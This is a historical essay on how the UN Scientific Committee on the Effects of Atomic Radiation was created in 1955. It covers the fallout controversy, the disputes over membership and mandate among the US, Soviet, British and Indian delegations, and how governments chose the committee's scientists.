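# National delegations and scientific agreement in UNSCEAR during the Cold War

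## What UNSCEAR is and why it was created

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is a body of scientists, sent by their governments, that estimates how much ionizing radiation people receive and what harm it does them. The UN General Assembly created it on 3 December 1955, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons in the open air and people in many countries had begun to fear the fallout. It began with fifteen member states and now has thirty-one. Each state's delegation has a representative, who speaks and votes for the state, as well as alternates and advisers.

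The committee's members review published research and the measurements that governments submit, and they report to the General Assembly. The committee sets no safety limits and has no power to tell governments what to do. Other organizations write the rules. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024) names the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization among the bodies whose joint safety standards take account of the committee's findings.

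### Radiation, fallout and the question of a safe dose

Ionizing radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons out of molecules. It includes X-rays and the rays and fast particles that radioactive atoms give off as they decay. In living tissue, it may damage a cell's DNA, and the cell may then die, repair itself or survive with an error. The dose is roughly the energy that the radiation leaves in a given mass of tissue.

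Everybody receives some radiation from nature, chiefly from radon gas, rocks and outer space. Governments that defended nuclear testing often mentioned this. In 1955, Australia's representative told the UN General Assembly's committee for political and security questions that radiation was nothing new and that people had lived with it since they first inhabited the earth (*First Committee, 777th Meeting*).

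Fallout is the radioactive material that falls back to the ground after a nuclear explosion. A bomb exploded near the ground sucks up soil or coral, and the heavier particles, called local fallout, drop downwind of the test within hours. The fine debris of a very large bomb rises into the stratosphere, stays there for months or years and comes down over the whole world. Strontium-90, which is part of this debris, caused particular worry in the 1950s. It takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, it passes from grass to cows to milk, and the body stores it in bone because it behaves chemically like calcium.

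Scientists divided the possible harm into somatic and genetic effects. Somatic effects occur in the person who receives the dose. A large dose causes radiation sickness within days or weeks, and smaller ones may lead to leukaemia or another cancer years later. Genetic effects appear in that person's descendants, because the radiation has changed the DNA in sperm or egg cells. The geneticist Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause heritable mutations in fruit flies.

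The harm done by fallout depended on whether there is a dose below which radiation is harmless, and nobody could determine this by observation. If there is no such dose and risk is proportional to dose, a person who receives a dose D runs an added risk of *a* × D, where *a* is a constant, however small D is. If N people each receive D, the expected number of extra cases is N × *a* × D. For example, suppose fallout adds a one-in-a-million chance of fatal cancer (an invented figure) for each of 2.7 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1955. About 2,700 of them would die of it. But if the body fully repairs the damage from any dose below a threshold T, and D is smaller than T, fallout would cause no deaths.

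Mortality statistics could not show whether the straight-line assumption or a threshold was correct, because 2,700 deaths spread over the globe and several decades would be undetectable among many millions of other cancer deaths. But the political difference was enormous. Under the straight-line assumption, every large test killed someone somewhere, whereas with a threshold a government could say, perhaps correctly, that its tests killed no one outside the immediate area.

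Many geneticists of the time already rejected a threshold for genetic effects. V. K. Krishna Menon, who spoke for India, relied on them when he told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that any dose of radiation, however slight, induced mutations in the human organism (*First Committee, 780th Meeting*, 1955). The evidence for leukaemia and other cancers was much thinner. The argument continues today. In *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, Von Hippel (2026) complains that the current American government is giving visibility to a fringe theory that low doses are good for people. In November 2026 the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, asked regulators for a simpler approach to very low doses, in proportion to the risk.

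### The test of 1 March 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Bravo, had a yield of about 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers had expected, and the wind carried coral dust and bomb debris eastward over inhabited atolls and an American weather station. *Some Effects of Ionizing Radiation on Human Beings*, by Cronkite, Bond and Dunham, collects the medical findings on the Marshallese and Americans exposed to the fallout. Charles Dunham ran the Division of Biology and Medicine at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built the bombs. He wrote in the foreword that the medical team had cared for these people and had also gathered extensive observations on radiation injury.

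A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, was fishing east of Bikini that morning, outside the area the American government had declared dangerous. White ash fell on the deck for hours. The 23 men aboard were ill by the time they got home two weeks later, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese inspectors found radioactive tuna in the markets, and fear about food grew into a national campaign against nuclear weapons. The matter was now diplomatic as well as medical, because an American test had injured Japanese citizens on the high seas. In early April Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, proposed a "standstill" on testing until the United Nations could agree on controls.

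The official American response reassured few people. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press at the end of March 1954 that the boat must have been well inside the danger area. When the United States later asked the General Assembly to take up the subject of radiation, it wrote in its covering memorandum that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing does not constitute a threat to human health". Menon read that sentence to the First Committee and cited the Japanese fishermen and the victims of Hiroshima in reply.

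There were good reasons for this distrust. The states that tested bombs held most of the measurements of fallout and kept many of them secret, partly because intelligence officers could learn how a rival's bomb worked from the same dust that doctors studied for strontium. These states also had good reason to tell only the reassuring part of the truth. For example, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain's 1957 tests would be high air bursts without heavy fallout. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that he presumably meant local fallout, since exploding a bomb at high altitude increases global fallout. In New York, the Soviet government denounced testing, but it published almost nothing about the fallout from its own tests.

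National reports by eminent scientists were one possible remedy, and two came out in June 1956, when UNSCEAR had only just begun work. One was by the U.S. National Academy of Sciences and the other by the British Medical Research Council. Both were serious science, but the Academy's scientists had negotiated the content of their study with the Atomic Energy Commission and the British council, so the reports were not the independent checks on each other that they appeared to be. On 12 July 1956 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote to Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, that it was already analysing both reports at his committee's request, along with an article by Muller titled *Race Poisoning by Radiation*. A government in Moscow or Delhi had little reason to base its view of fallout on reports produced and used in this way.

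### Who stood where in 1955

By the autumn of 1955 nearly every government at the United Nations wanted some kind of international study. Brazil's representative said in the First Committee on 4 November that opinion seemed unanimous in favour of a scientific committee. Governments differed, however, on what they wanted from it.

The United States and Britain wanted a small technical committee that would stay out of weapons policy. James Wadsworth, for the United States, said that the committee would not handle political, economic or social questions and that its chief concern had to be scientific effectiveness. Sir Pierson Dixon, for Britain, thought military matters were quite out of place in the committee. He also saw no reason to separate fallout from other sources of radiation, because a mutation was equally serious whether a bomb or a power station had caused it.

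Vasily Kuznetsov rejected this on behalf of the Soviet Union, which tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb eighteen days later. He argued that test explosions were the chief source of the danger, and that comparing them with the controlled radiation of peaceful atomic energy was like comparing a hurricane with a fan. He wanted the Assembly to respond to the public demand for an end to testing, and said that only a ban on nuclear weapons would remove the danger altogether.

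Each side's framing served its interests. Counting fallout together with radiation from rocks, hospitals and reactors makes the share from bombs look small, while considering fallout alone draws attention to the states that produce it. A long scientific inquiry also suited any government that wished to go on testing, because the Assembly could wait for the facts before taking a position on a halt. The Anglo-American case still had merit, since Dixon was right that radiation's effect on tissue does not depend on its source, but these interests explain why delegates fought over wording that looks innocuous today.

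Several governments were aligned with neither the United States nor the Soviet Union. Sweden was neutral and had a strong school of radiation physics, and Dixon credited it as one of the first governments to propose an international study. India was the most active of the non-aligned states. Menon made no motion on India's behalf asking the First Committee to stop the tests, but he supported an amendment from Indonesia and Syria on experimental explosions. His main scientific point was a reply to the argument from natural radiation. He said that human beings had adapted to a certain level, and that an increase above it might be as disastrous as a significant change in temperature. He added that countries with no commitment in the nuclear field might be the best judges of the evidence.

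The sponsors had planned for eleven members, and bargaining in the First Committee raised the number to fifteen. UNSCEAR gives the original list. Sorted by the defence treaties in force in 1955, it looks like this:

| Position in 1955 | Original members |
|---|---|
| The United States and states with a defence treaty with it | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Mexico, United Kingdom, United States |
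| The Soviet Union and its treaty ally | Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union |
| States allied with neither | Egypt, India, Sweden |

The countries in the first row were less united than the grouping suggests. The Latin American states had signed a defence pact with the United States in 1947, but they openly opposed it on the size of the committee. Japan was an American ally, but the American test had injured its fishermen, and it was not yet a member of the United Nations. Even so, the Soviet representative could count on only one vote besides his own.

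### From the resolution to the present

- **3 December 1955.** The Assembly adopted resolution 913 (X), which created the committee. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955) notes that it did so without a vote. The year 1956, which turns up in some later writing, is a mistake.
- **14–23 March 1956.** The committee held its first full session, according to the IAEA's *UNSCEAR*, a short history by the International Atomic Energy Agency.
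- **14 November 1957.** The Assembly asked the committee to finish its report as early as possible, so that a conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy could have it the following year.
- **June 1958.** The committee adopted its first report and sent it to the Secretary-General on 13 June. He distributed it on 10 August, as a United Nations document from that year relates. The printed volume, the UN General Assembly's *Report* (1958), runs to 228 pages.
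- **1962 and 1963.** A second substantive report followed in 1962. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere. The IAEA credits the two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty. That is the judgement of a sister agency, and it leaves open how much the science moved the negotiators.

The committee still meets every year, now in Vienna, and since 1973 its remit has expressly covered the risks of radiation from all sources. Its May 2024 session brought together around 180 scientists from 30 member states and 10 international organizations, according to the UN Information Service (2024). For one of the two studies approved there, on public exposure, 57 experts from 20 countries and four observers reviewed data from 61 states. Governments seem content with the arrangement. Canada's representative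 told a United Nations debate in October 2024 that UNSCEAR still won consensus support "in an increasingly divided world". The committee's present difficulty is money. In the UN General Assembly's *Efectos de las radiaciones atómicas* (2025), the resolution for the committee's seventieth anniversary, member states praised and reaffirmed its independence of judgement and warned that a hiring freeze would delay its work.

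The scientific agreement that UNSCEAR reached in 1958 was not predictable in 1955. Dixon had told the First Committee that consensus was extraordinarily hard to reach even among the geneticists of one country, and he therefore argued against asking the new body for a collective evaluation. UNSCEAR then drew its scientists from fifteen countries, and governments chose them. Three of those governments were testing or preparing to test hydrogen bombs, and the two most powerful disagreed publicly about whether the tests should stop. The states allied with Washington had enough votes to pass a text over Soviet objections, but in June 1958 every delegation, including the Soviet one, accepted the same technical report on the effects of radiation on human beings. They did so after Soviet and Indian proposals on ending the tests were voted down.

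## Deciding which states sit and what they may be asked

In the autumn of 1955 the United States and India each asked the General Assembly to discuss radiation, so the agenda item had two halves. The American half dealt with co-ordinating information on health and safety. The Indian half included "the effects of experimental explosions of thermo-nuclear bombs", a subject the United States would have preferred to leave out. The IAEA later credited both countries with initiating UNSCEAR. In the first days of November the First Committee had to turn the two requests into one resolution that settled which states would have seats on the new committee and what the Assembly would ask their scientists to do.

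### Why Washington and London sponsored the draft

The American government had been divided. The State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a United Nations study, which was likely to give critics of American tests a regular platform. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted the United States to support one, because a sponsor would keep some control over it. Lodge prevailed and introduced the draft resolution himself, and Charles Dunham of the Atomic Energy Commission worked for its passage.

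The eight governments that sponsored the draft, including the United States, Britain and Australia, had control mostly because they wrote the first text. Other states had to propose changes to it, as India, the Soviet Union, Indonesia, Syria and the Latin American states all did. Each change needed a majority in the Assembly, where the United States usually had one.

The sponsors also gave public reasons, which were probably sincere. The United Nations' *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955) records the Assembly's debate on 3 December. Wadsworth, for the United States, argued that people needed to understand radiation if the world was to enjoy the benefits of the peaceful atom. Dixon, for Britain, spoke of a deep-rooted anxiety about the biological development of the human species, and wanted machinery to establish the facts in a field so open to speculation. Public fear of radiation also threatened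 two plans that the British government had announced within a few days of each other in February 1955, a programme of nuclear power stations and the building of a hydrogen bomb. A sober report by eminent scientists might protect them.

### Eleven seats or fifteen

The draft named eleven states: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Japan, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership lists in the United Nations yearbook show that seven of them already sat on the committee that had advised the Secretary-General on that August's Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Brazil's representative said that his country had been included automatically for that reason. The sponsors then added Australia, Czechoslovakia, Japan and Sweden. No Spanish-speaking, Arab or African state was on the list.

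Dixon defended the proposed committee on 4 November. According to the UN General Assembly's minutes, he thought that a team of eleven, with alternates and advisers, would work best. He also thought that the case was exceptional and that geography should matter less than having scientists whose colleagues around the world respected them. Denmark had hinted that the Swedish member might call on scientists from the other Scandinavian countries. Dixon suggested a similar solution for Argentina, which had also been left out and had complained that nobody on the committee would speak Spanish. Wadsworth said that a larger committee would be unwieldy.

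The argument about size was weaker than it sounded, because every state could send alternates and consultants, and the number of seats was therefore a poor guide to attendance. Dixon also assumed that the sponsors had picked the countries with the most experienced scientists, although much of their list came from a conference committee. Neither he nor Wadsworth developed the better argument for a small body, which was that fifteen governments have more opportunities than eleven to hold up a text.

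Menon, for India, objected to the concentration of seats among the nuclear powers and their friends. He warned against an oligarchy in atomic energy and proposed adding Egypt and Mexico, but did not ask the testing states to leave. He preferred judges from uncommitted countries but said he did not mean to suggest that Soviet or American scientists would not be objective. The uncommitted countries had few fallout measurements of their own, so a committee composed entirely of them would have depended on whatever the testing states chose to release.

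The twenty Latin American governments could supply two-thirds of a majority by themselves. The Assembly had sixty members, but France was staying away that month in protest at the Assembly's decision to debate Algeria, so thirty votes were enough. José Vicente Trujillo of Ecuador, speaking for all twenty governments, proposed Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt. He pointed out that the draft gave four seats to the "Anglo-Saxon countries" and only one to Latin America, which was practically a whole continent. He added that the scientists of the four countries he proposed were fully up to the standard of the others.

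His list looks designed to gather support. Egypt and Mexico were also India's candidates, Egypt would please the Arab states, and Belgium gave western Europe another seat. Wadsworth regretted having to oppose Latin America and said that Washington had settled its position before it saw the amendment. The First Committee added all four states.

This quarrel affected the balance of votes in a way one might not expect. The table below compares the sponsors' list, the list as the Soviet Union wanted to extend it, and the list the Assembly adopted. It groups states by the defence treaties in force in 1955.

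| Membership | United States and allies | Soviet Union and allies | Allied with neither | Majority if all vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' draft: 11 states | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Draft plus the People's Republic of China and Romania: 13 states | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Adopted list: 15 states | 10 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Washington resisted the enlargement, but it improved the American voting position. With eleven members, the United States could have lost one ally in a contested vote and still won. With fifteen, it could lose two, and its side held exactly two-thirds of the seats. Under the Soviet list, it could not have lost any, and the vote of Japan, whose fishermen had been injured, would have been decisive. To carry a motion with all fifteen members voting, Moscow needed its ally Czechoslovakia, all three uncommitted states and three governments that had defence treaties with the United States.

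These totals assume that allies vote together, which the Latin Americans had just declined to do. Egypt was also less neutral than its place in the table suggests, since it had bought arms from Czechoslovakia that September. But on any plausible count, the American side could block a resolution against nuclear tests, while the Soviet side could not block anything. With so lopsided a membership, the majority could pass a report without Soviet endorsement, but the Soviet Union could then call it the work of Washington's friends.

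The seats belonged to states, as the United States emphasized. Wadsworth told the Assembly that the committee would be "a governmental body", although its members would be scientists. Brazil liked the arrangement because a country could support its delegate with all its laboratories, whereas even an outstanding expert acting alone could offer only personal knowledge.

### Why China was left out

Kuznetsov, for the Soviet Union, asked for seats for the People's Republic of China and Romania, partly on scientific grounds. He said that radiation does not stop at frontiers, and that without the People's Republic the committee would lose the experience of Chinese scientists and information from a vast area of the world. Dixon answered that a United Nations inquiry had to respect the organization's decisions on who represented its members.

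The Assembly had taken such a decision on 20 September, by 42 votes to 12 with 6 abstentions, according to a United Nations table of the session's resolutions. The decision shelved for that session any proposal to seat the government in Beijing in place of the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The Nationalists therefore kept China's seat, and they also sat on the Disarmament Commission. Yet the sponsors did not offer them a place on the radiation committee either. They may have remembered that the Soviet Union boycotted the Security Council in 1950 over China's seat. A Nationalist delegate might well have led the Soviet Union to keep its scientists at home. As a result, the committee had no Chinese member until the People's Republic joined in 1986.

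A state did not have to belong to the United Nations to get a seat. Romania did not join until 14 December, but Japan was not a member either, and the sponsors wrote a separate paragraph into their draft so that the Secretary-General could invite its government. The restriction was in the phrase "States Members of the United Nations or members of the specialized agencies". Specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization, have their own membership. The phrase let in Japan and West Germany, which belonged to several of them, and kept out the People's Republic of China and East Germany.

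The limit applied to information as well as seats. Under the draft, the committee would work on reports from these states and send its documents to the same states. India wanted to remove the limit. On 2 November, according to the UN General Assembly's minutes, Menon said that it made no difference whether the material came from states properly so called or from "territories" or "countries". Two days later he said that such restrictions would be as out of place here as in meteorology or the control of epidemics. He stressed that he was not trying to get anyone admitted to anything.

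The First Committee refused, and Menon brought two narrower amendments to the full Assembly on 3 December. One would have let the scientific committee use information "furnished to it" by anyone, and the other would have removed the limit on who should receive its documents. Menon argued that the sponsors' own text referred to "man and his environment" and to the widest distribution of all available data, and he did not see how the Assembly could say this and then refuse to look at part of mankind. Wadsworth replied that, whatever Menon's motives, the amendments reopened political questions that the Assembly had already settled.

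The Assembly rejected the first amendment by 28 votes to 21 and the second by 30 to 22. The first would have passed if four governments had changed from no to yes. Both votes were much closer than the one in September that kept Beijing's claim off the agenda. Only 18 governments had voted against or abstained then, so at least three of the 21 that backed India's first amendment had earlier helped to block the claim. These governments were prepared to read measurements from outside the approved list, although they would not discuss seating Beijing's diplomats.

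The exclusion served Washington politically because it kept the committee from becoming a first step towards recognition of Beijing. It also left a large gap in the data on world fallout. The United Nations roster for 1955 gives China an area of 9.7 million square kilometres and more people than any other country. Much of China also lies downwind of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so Chinese measurements might have given the committee information about Soviet explosions that Moscow did not publish. The Assembly did leave a small opening for Chinese data, because a later paragraph called on "all concerned" to make their studies available and did not specify who they were.

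### What the committee was to examine

The sponsors wanted the committee to collect and compare information about radiation and its effects. Other governments tried to widen its task to include ending nuclear tests, protection against radiation and a joint assessment of the evidence.

The Soviet Union wanted the Assembly to call for an agreement prohibiting nuclear weapons, with an end to test explosions as the first step. Marian Naszkowski of Poland gave the fullest argument for dealing with tests and radiation together. He said that laboratories and factories can control the radiation they produce, but nobody can foresee all the effects of an explosion. The Bikini test had shown that an explosion could be dangerous 250 kilometres away and that the danger might last for months. He thought radiation was worth studying, but that research would protect nobody unless governments also took action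 on the explosions.

The sponsors told Kuznetsov that weapons were a matter for the Disarmament Commission, and did not answer him on the physics. He would not accept this, perhaps partly because of the commission's membership. The Soviet Union was the only communist state among its twelve members, which made it even less favourable to Moscow than the radiation committee.

The First Committee rejected the Indonesian and Syrian amendment on experimental explosions, which India supported, by 36 votes to 16, with 7 abstentions. This count comes from a correction that the UN General Assembly issued on 16 November because it had listed Costa Rica, which abstained, among the supporters. The Soviet bloc had five members in the Assembly at the time. If all five voted for the amendment, so did eleven other governments.

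This vote gave the governments that tested bombs a committee to which they could safely send scientists. Delegates in New York would have to discuss strontium in milk, but they would not be required to defend or attack national policy. The drawback was that the committee could describe a harm but was not instructed to say how governments might prevent it, even though everyone in the room already knew that the most direct way was to stop the tests.

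The Soviet Union also wanted the text to single out test explosions as a source of radiation. Sir Percy Spender of Australia had already argued for counting every source. He added up exposure over thirty years, which is roughly a human generation and so a natural period for studying heredity, and measured it in roentgens, an old unit of exposure to X-rays and similar radiation. By his figures, a person at sea level received about 1.5 roentgens from outer space, up to 3 from soil and rocks, and about 1 from potassium in the body. Medical X-rays added perhaps 0.5 in a country with good health services. He said reactors and bombs had only slightly increased the total.

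Spender's figures are averages, while the Poles were talking about people near an explosion, and a small average increase is compatible with a large dose on one atoll. Still, nobody can judge the size of an increase without knowing the existing level, and on this point the sponsors had the better scientific case. The adopted text covers all ionizing radiation and mentions fallout as part of it. This scope gave the testing states a favorable comparison, and it gave the committee a subject that it could study consistently and that would still exist if the tests stopped.

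**Protection and treatment.** Poland and the Soviet Union wanted the committee to gather research on how to protect people from radiation and treat those it had injured. Dixon objected that the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office were already working on this. Kuznetsov reasonably replied that the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an association of experts that recommended dose limits, was already studying radiation too. If overlap counted against a subject, it counted against much of what the sponsors themselves were proposing. Kuznetsov wanted the new committee to co-ordinate such work.

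The attempt to include protection in the committee's mandate failed. In Poland's speech, Naszkowski cited Polish research according to which nobody should receive more than 0.01 roentgen a day, and he acknowledged that this was lower than the generally accepted level. A committee with a mandate on protection would have had to choose between figures like these, and any choice would have meant calling some government's factories or hospitals unsafe. American radiologists had a related worry. Gioacchino Failla, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, feared that a United Nations committee might become a political agency and undermine the authority of the International Commission. Leaving protection out kept the two bodies' roles separate. It also meant that a government that accepted all the committee's findings would still have to look elsewhere for a safe limit.

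India proposed an amendment to have the committee collectively evaluate the reports it received. Otherwise, the Assembly might get national papers, some reassuring and others alarming, with no overall conclusion. Dixon opposed the amendment because he doubted that geneticists could agree. He said the first task was to gather the facts, and the committee could then decide for itself, on scientific grounds, how useful each report was.

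His objection honestly reflected the state of genetics, and it protected the new body from failing publicly at its first attempt. It was also convenient, because a committee that merely graded reports would be unlikely to announce how many people fallout would harm. India's version was riskier but much closer to what the public wanted to know.

Carlos Romulo of the Philippines made two further suggestions that would have changed the committee's character. One was that the United Nations set up its own service to monitor radiation, with posts in regions where nobody was measuring it. The other was that the powers testing bombs might invite the committee to watch, provided that each side did so. Romulo said that, in the interests of harmony, he had not formally proposed the monitoring service. The committee therefore began without its own instruments and depended on governments for measurements.

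### The text and the votes

The First Committee adopted the amended draft on 7 November, at its 782nd meeting, as the UN General Assembly's catalogue records. The vote was unanimous. In the resolution that followed, the Assembly asked the committee to do six things:

- receive and assemble what the approved states furnished, namely reports on radiation levels in the environment and reports on scientific work about its effects;
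- recommend uniform methods for collecting samples and measuring their radioactivity;
- compile the reports on levels into an integrated whole;
- review the national reports on effects, and evaluate each one to determine its usefulness for the committee's purposes;
- report progress every year and produce by 1 July 1958, or sooner if the facts allowed, a summary of the evidence on levels and effects, with its evaluations and suggestions for further research;
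- send documents and evaluations to the Secretary-General, who would publish them and distribute them to the approved states.

The text lets the committee make recommendations only about methods of measurement. This power was modest but useful, because two countries that measure radioactivity differently cannot tell whether a difference in their milk readings comes from the milk or the instruments. The text follows Britain's position on evaluation. The United Nations yearbook shortened the mandate to "receive, assemble, evaluate and disseminate", which gives no sign of the dispute over "evaluate".

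The compromise was less restrictive than Dixon may have intended. The committee had to produce one summary by a fixed date. If one national report assumed a threshold for leukaemia and another did not, whoever wrote the summary would have to decide between them or explain why nobody could, and either would be a judgement about the evidence as a whole. Dixon had also asked for terms flexible enough to allow new tasks if the first studies showed a need. The scientists could therefore move towards a collective evaluation without breaking their instructions, though no government could demand one.

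India obtained two smaller changes. The sponsors had wanted a yearly report "if appropriate", and they agreed to delete those words so that the committee could not go three years without reporting. They also agreed that the Assembly would send the committee the records of the debate, so the scientists received as official papers all the speeches about stopping the tests, a subject the sponsors had kept out of the mandate.

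The votes for which there are figures show how differently the Assembly treated the disputed points:

| Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve the question of China's representation, 20 September | 42 | 12 | 6 |
| Indonesian and Syrian amendment on experimental explosions, November | 16 | 36 | 7 |
| Indian amendment to accept information from any source, 3 December | 21 | 28 | 8 |
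| Indian amendment to remove the limit on distribution, 3 December | 22 | 30 | 7 |

Nobody asked for a vote on the resolution as a whole, and the president of the Assembly declared it adopted. Kuznetsov had just criticised it for not mentioning tests, excluding some states and their data, denying China and Romania seats, and omitting protection and treatment. He supported it because he still expected it to have a useful influence on international co-operation. The Soviet Union gained more from a place on an imperfect committee than from a protest, especially since the Western powers would otherwise run a study without it. For the sponsors, Soviet support justified making the small concessions and keeping the text narrow. Kuznetsov said that United Nations bodies could still adopt the Soviet proposals later, and in 1958 the Soviet delegation raised the ending of tests in the committee itself.

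## Choosing the scientists and defining whom they speak for

After the Assembly gave the fifteen seats to states, each government had to choose a scientist to fill its seat. The delegates in New York argued about how many scientists a government could name, but said almost nothing about whether the scientists would speak for their governments or for themselves. The second question matters more for judging the agreement of 1958.

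### Three ways to hold a seat

An expert can serve on an international body as an instructed delegate, as a government-picked expert or in a personal capacity.

An instructed delegate, like an ambassador, presents a government's position. The government sends instructions before the meeting, the delegate asks for new ones if the text changes, and accepting a text commits the government. A government-picked expert also depends on a government for the seat and can be replaced the next year, but nobody at home dictates the expert's scientific judgement. An expert serving in a personal capacity speaks for no government, even if one proposed the appointment.

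| Role | Who chooses the person | Who decides what the person accepts | What acceptance of a text means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed delegate | The government | The government | The government agrees |
| Government-picked expert | The government | The expert | A scientist whom the government trusts agrees |
| Expert in a personal capacity | The body or its electors, sometimes from governments' nominees | The expert | One specialist agrees |

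When delegates acting on government instructions accept a report, it has political weight, but readers may suspect that the governments bargained over the facts. Independent experts largely avoid that suspicion, though any government can say that it never agreed with them. Experts chosen by governments offer some of both advantages, because they are scientists and a government finds it awkward to disown someone it chose.

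Outsiders can hardly tell an instructed delegate from an expert whom the government chose but did not instruct, because a scientist who shares the government's views will vote the same way in either case. Good evidence of instructions would be a telegram from the capital, or a request for delay while a delegate consulted it. A delegate's acceptance of a finding that the government disliked would suggest independence. Within a single meeting, the same person may also be free to judge the evidence on leukaemia but under orders on weapons tests.

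### "One scientist" or "scientists"

The sponsors' draft asked each government for "one scientist", but India wanted it to say "scientists". According to the UN General Assembly's minutes of 4 November 1955, India's delegate, Menon, argued that one person could not do the work alone and would have to nominate colleagues himself. He said this would give that scientist the government's power to designate its own representatives, and that no delegation to an international conference worked that way. He thought the sponsors intended the same thing as India and had only worded their draft badly.

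India had spoken more than any other country about a strictly scientific spirit and uncommitted judges, but it also defended governments' control over their delegations. The two positions are compatible, since a government outside both blocs might well trust scientists it chose itself more than a network of eminent specialists who mostly worked in the West. Menon also wanted to drop the word "scientific" from the committee's title, although he did not press hard for this. He said he assumed the new body would not pursue science for its own sake.

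Dixon feared that the plural wording would make the committee unwieldy. He preferred Canada's suggestion that each scientist be allowed alternates and consultants, because people of the right standing would have heavy commitments at home. He also defended the word "scientific", since eminent scientists would want assurance about the character of the work before agreeing to come. Brazil argued that appointing a country brings in all of its laboratories, which was a reason to favour large delegations and oppose any scheme for electing individuals.

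The resolution incorporated the Canadian idea by asking each of the fifteen governments to designate "one scientist, with alternates and consultants as appropriate, to be its representative". This met India's needs because governments would name everyone in their delegations. It also kept the committee small, as Britain wanted, because each state had only one representative.

The clause required a scientist but did not specify a field, a standard of eminence or a term of office. It did not bar officials, and it had no rule about government instructions to the scientist. It combined the word "representative", which suggests an instructed delegate, with "scientist", which suggests an expert. The Assembly already had a clearer model in the International Law Commission, which it set up in 1947. Governments nominated candidates for the Commission, and the Assembly elected fifteen of them for their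 personal competence. The radiation scientists were not elected, and a government could replace its own at any time.

The committee tolerated the ambiguity about whom its members spoke for. In its 1964 report, UNSCEAR's *List of scientific experts, members of national delegations* (1964) describes them as both. The ambiguity was probably useful, because each government could decide whether to instruct its scientist without having to tell the others.

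### The people whom governments chose

Most of the leading delegates came from institutions that the state owned or paid for, and several came from atomic energy agencies.

| State | Delegate | Post |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Shields Warren, representative | Pathologist in Boston; former director of the Atomic Energy Commission's biology division and vice-chairman of its advisers |
| United States | Merril Eisenbud | Manager of the Atomic Energy Commission's New York office |
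| Soviet Union | A. V. Lebedinsky, representative | Physiologist; director of the Institute of Biophysics in Moscow |
| United Kingdom | E. E. Pochin, representative in 1958 | Director of the Medical Research Council's Department of Clinical Research |
| United Kingdom | W. G. Marley, alternate in 1958 | Head of health physics at the atomic research establishment at Harwell |
| Sweden | Rolf Sievert, representative | Professor of radiophysics in Stockholm |
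| Brazil | Carlos Chagas, representative | Professor at the Institute of Biophysics, University of Brazil |
| Australia | C. E. Eddy, representative in 1956 | Director of the Commonwealth X-ray and Radium Laboratory |

At the first session, in March 1956, the members elected Eddy as chairman and Chagas as vice-chairman (UNSCEAR, *Premier rapport annuel du Comité scientifique pour l'étude des effets des radiations*, 1956). Both men came from countries that had defence treaties with the United States but no nuclear weapons of their own. Eddy also sat on the committee that advised the Australian government on the safety of British nuclear tests in Australia, where Britain exploded six bombs in 1956. The chairman of an international study of fallout therefore had some responsibility for deciding whether particular explosions were safe. No rule prevented this, and a strict rule would have been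 hard to apply, because few people who had not worked with a testing programme knew much about fallout.

At a 1962 US congressional hearing, *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, chairman Chet Holifield asked for the UNSCEAR delegates' names, countries and scientific standing. Charles Dunham, who still ran the Atomic Energy Commission's biology division, supplied a list. The entries for Argentina, Australia, Belgium and Brazil cover eleven people and show how freely governments used the clause. All three Argentines worked for their country's atomic energy commission. The four Brazilians came from universities and research institutes, including a Jesuit priest who directed a physics institute in Rio de Janeiro. Australia sent Eddy's successor at the X-ray laboratory and a professor of zoology from Tasmania.

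Belgium's first-named delegate, J. A. Cohen, worked in the Netherlands, which had no seat on the committee. His employer was a medical laboratory in Rijswijk that belonged to the Dutch defence research organization. Dixon had recommended this kind of arrangement in 1955, and it gave the committee a specialist it would otherwise have lacked. But it also makes the count of votes by country only a rough guide to which countries' scientists took part.

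Fifteen governments choosing separately could easily leave a gap, because none was responsible for the mix of disciplines. Nobody in the table above was a geneticist by training, although heredity was the subject that most alarmed the public. In September 1956 Sterling Emerson, a geneticist on the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, explained that a World Health Organization study group on radiation and human heredity was meant to supplement the work of the United Nations committee, which "did not include any geneticists" (*Minutes, 57th Meeting of A.E.C. Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine*, 1956). Emerson may have been thinking only of the representatives. Governments could fill such gaps with alternates and consultants, and by 1962 Brazil's delegation included Crodowaldo Pavan, a specialist in fruit fly genetics.

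Brazil's point about national resources had some force, and access to exposed populations illustrates it best. After the second session, Eisenbud told colleagues about people in Brazil and India who live on naturally radioactive soil. The estimates were hundreds of thousands in Brazil and four million in India. Warren saw that India offered a good comparison, because fishing families lived on the radioactive monazite sand of the river banks and coast while farmers lived inland on ordinary soil. The Americans expected both countries to resent any pressure for the data, and Warren suggested helping to train local scientists instead. India's delegation could ask its own government for access to those villages, which an outside expert, however distinguished, could not have examined without that government's goodwill.

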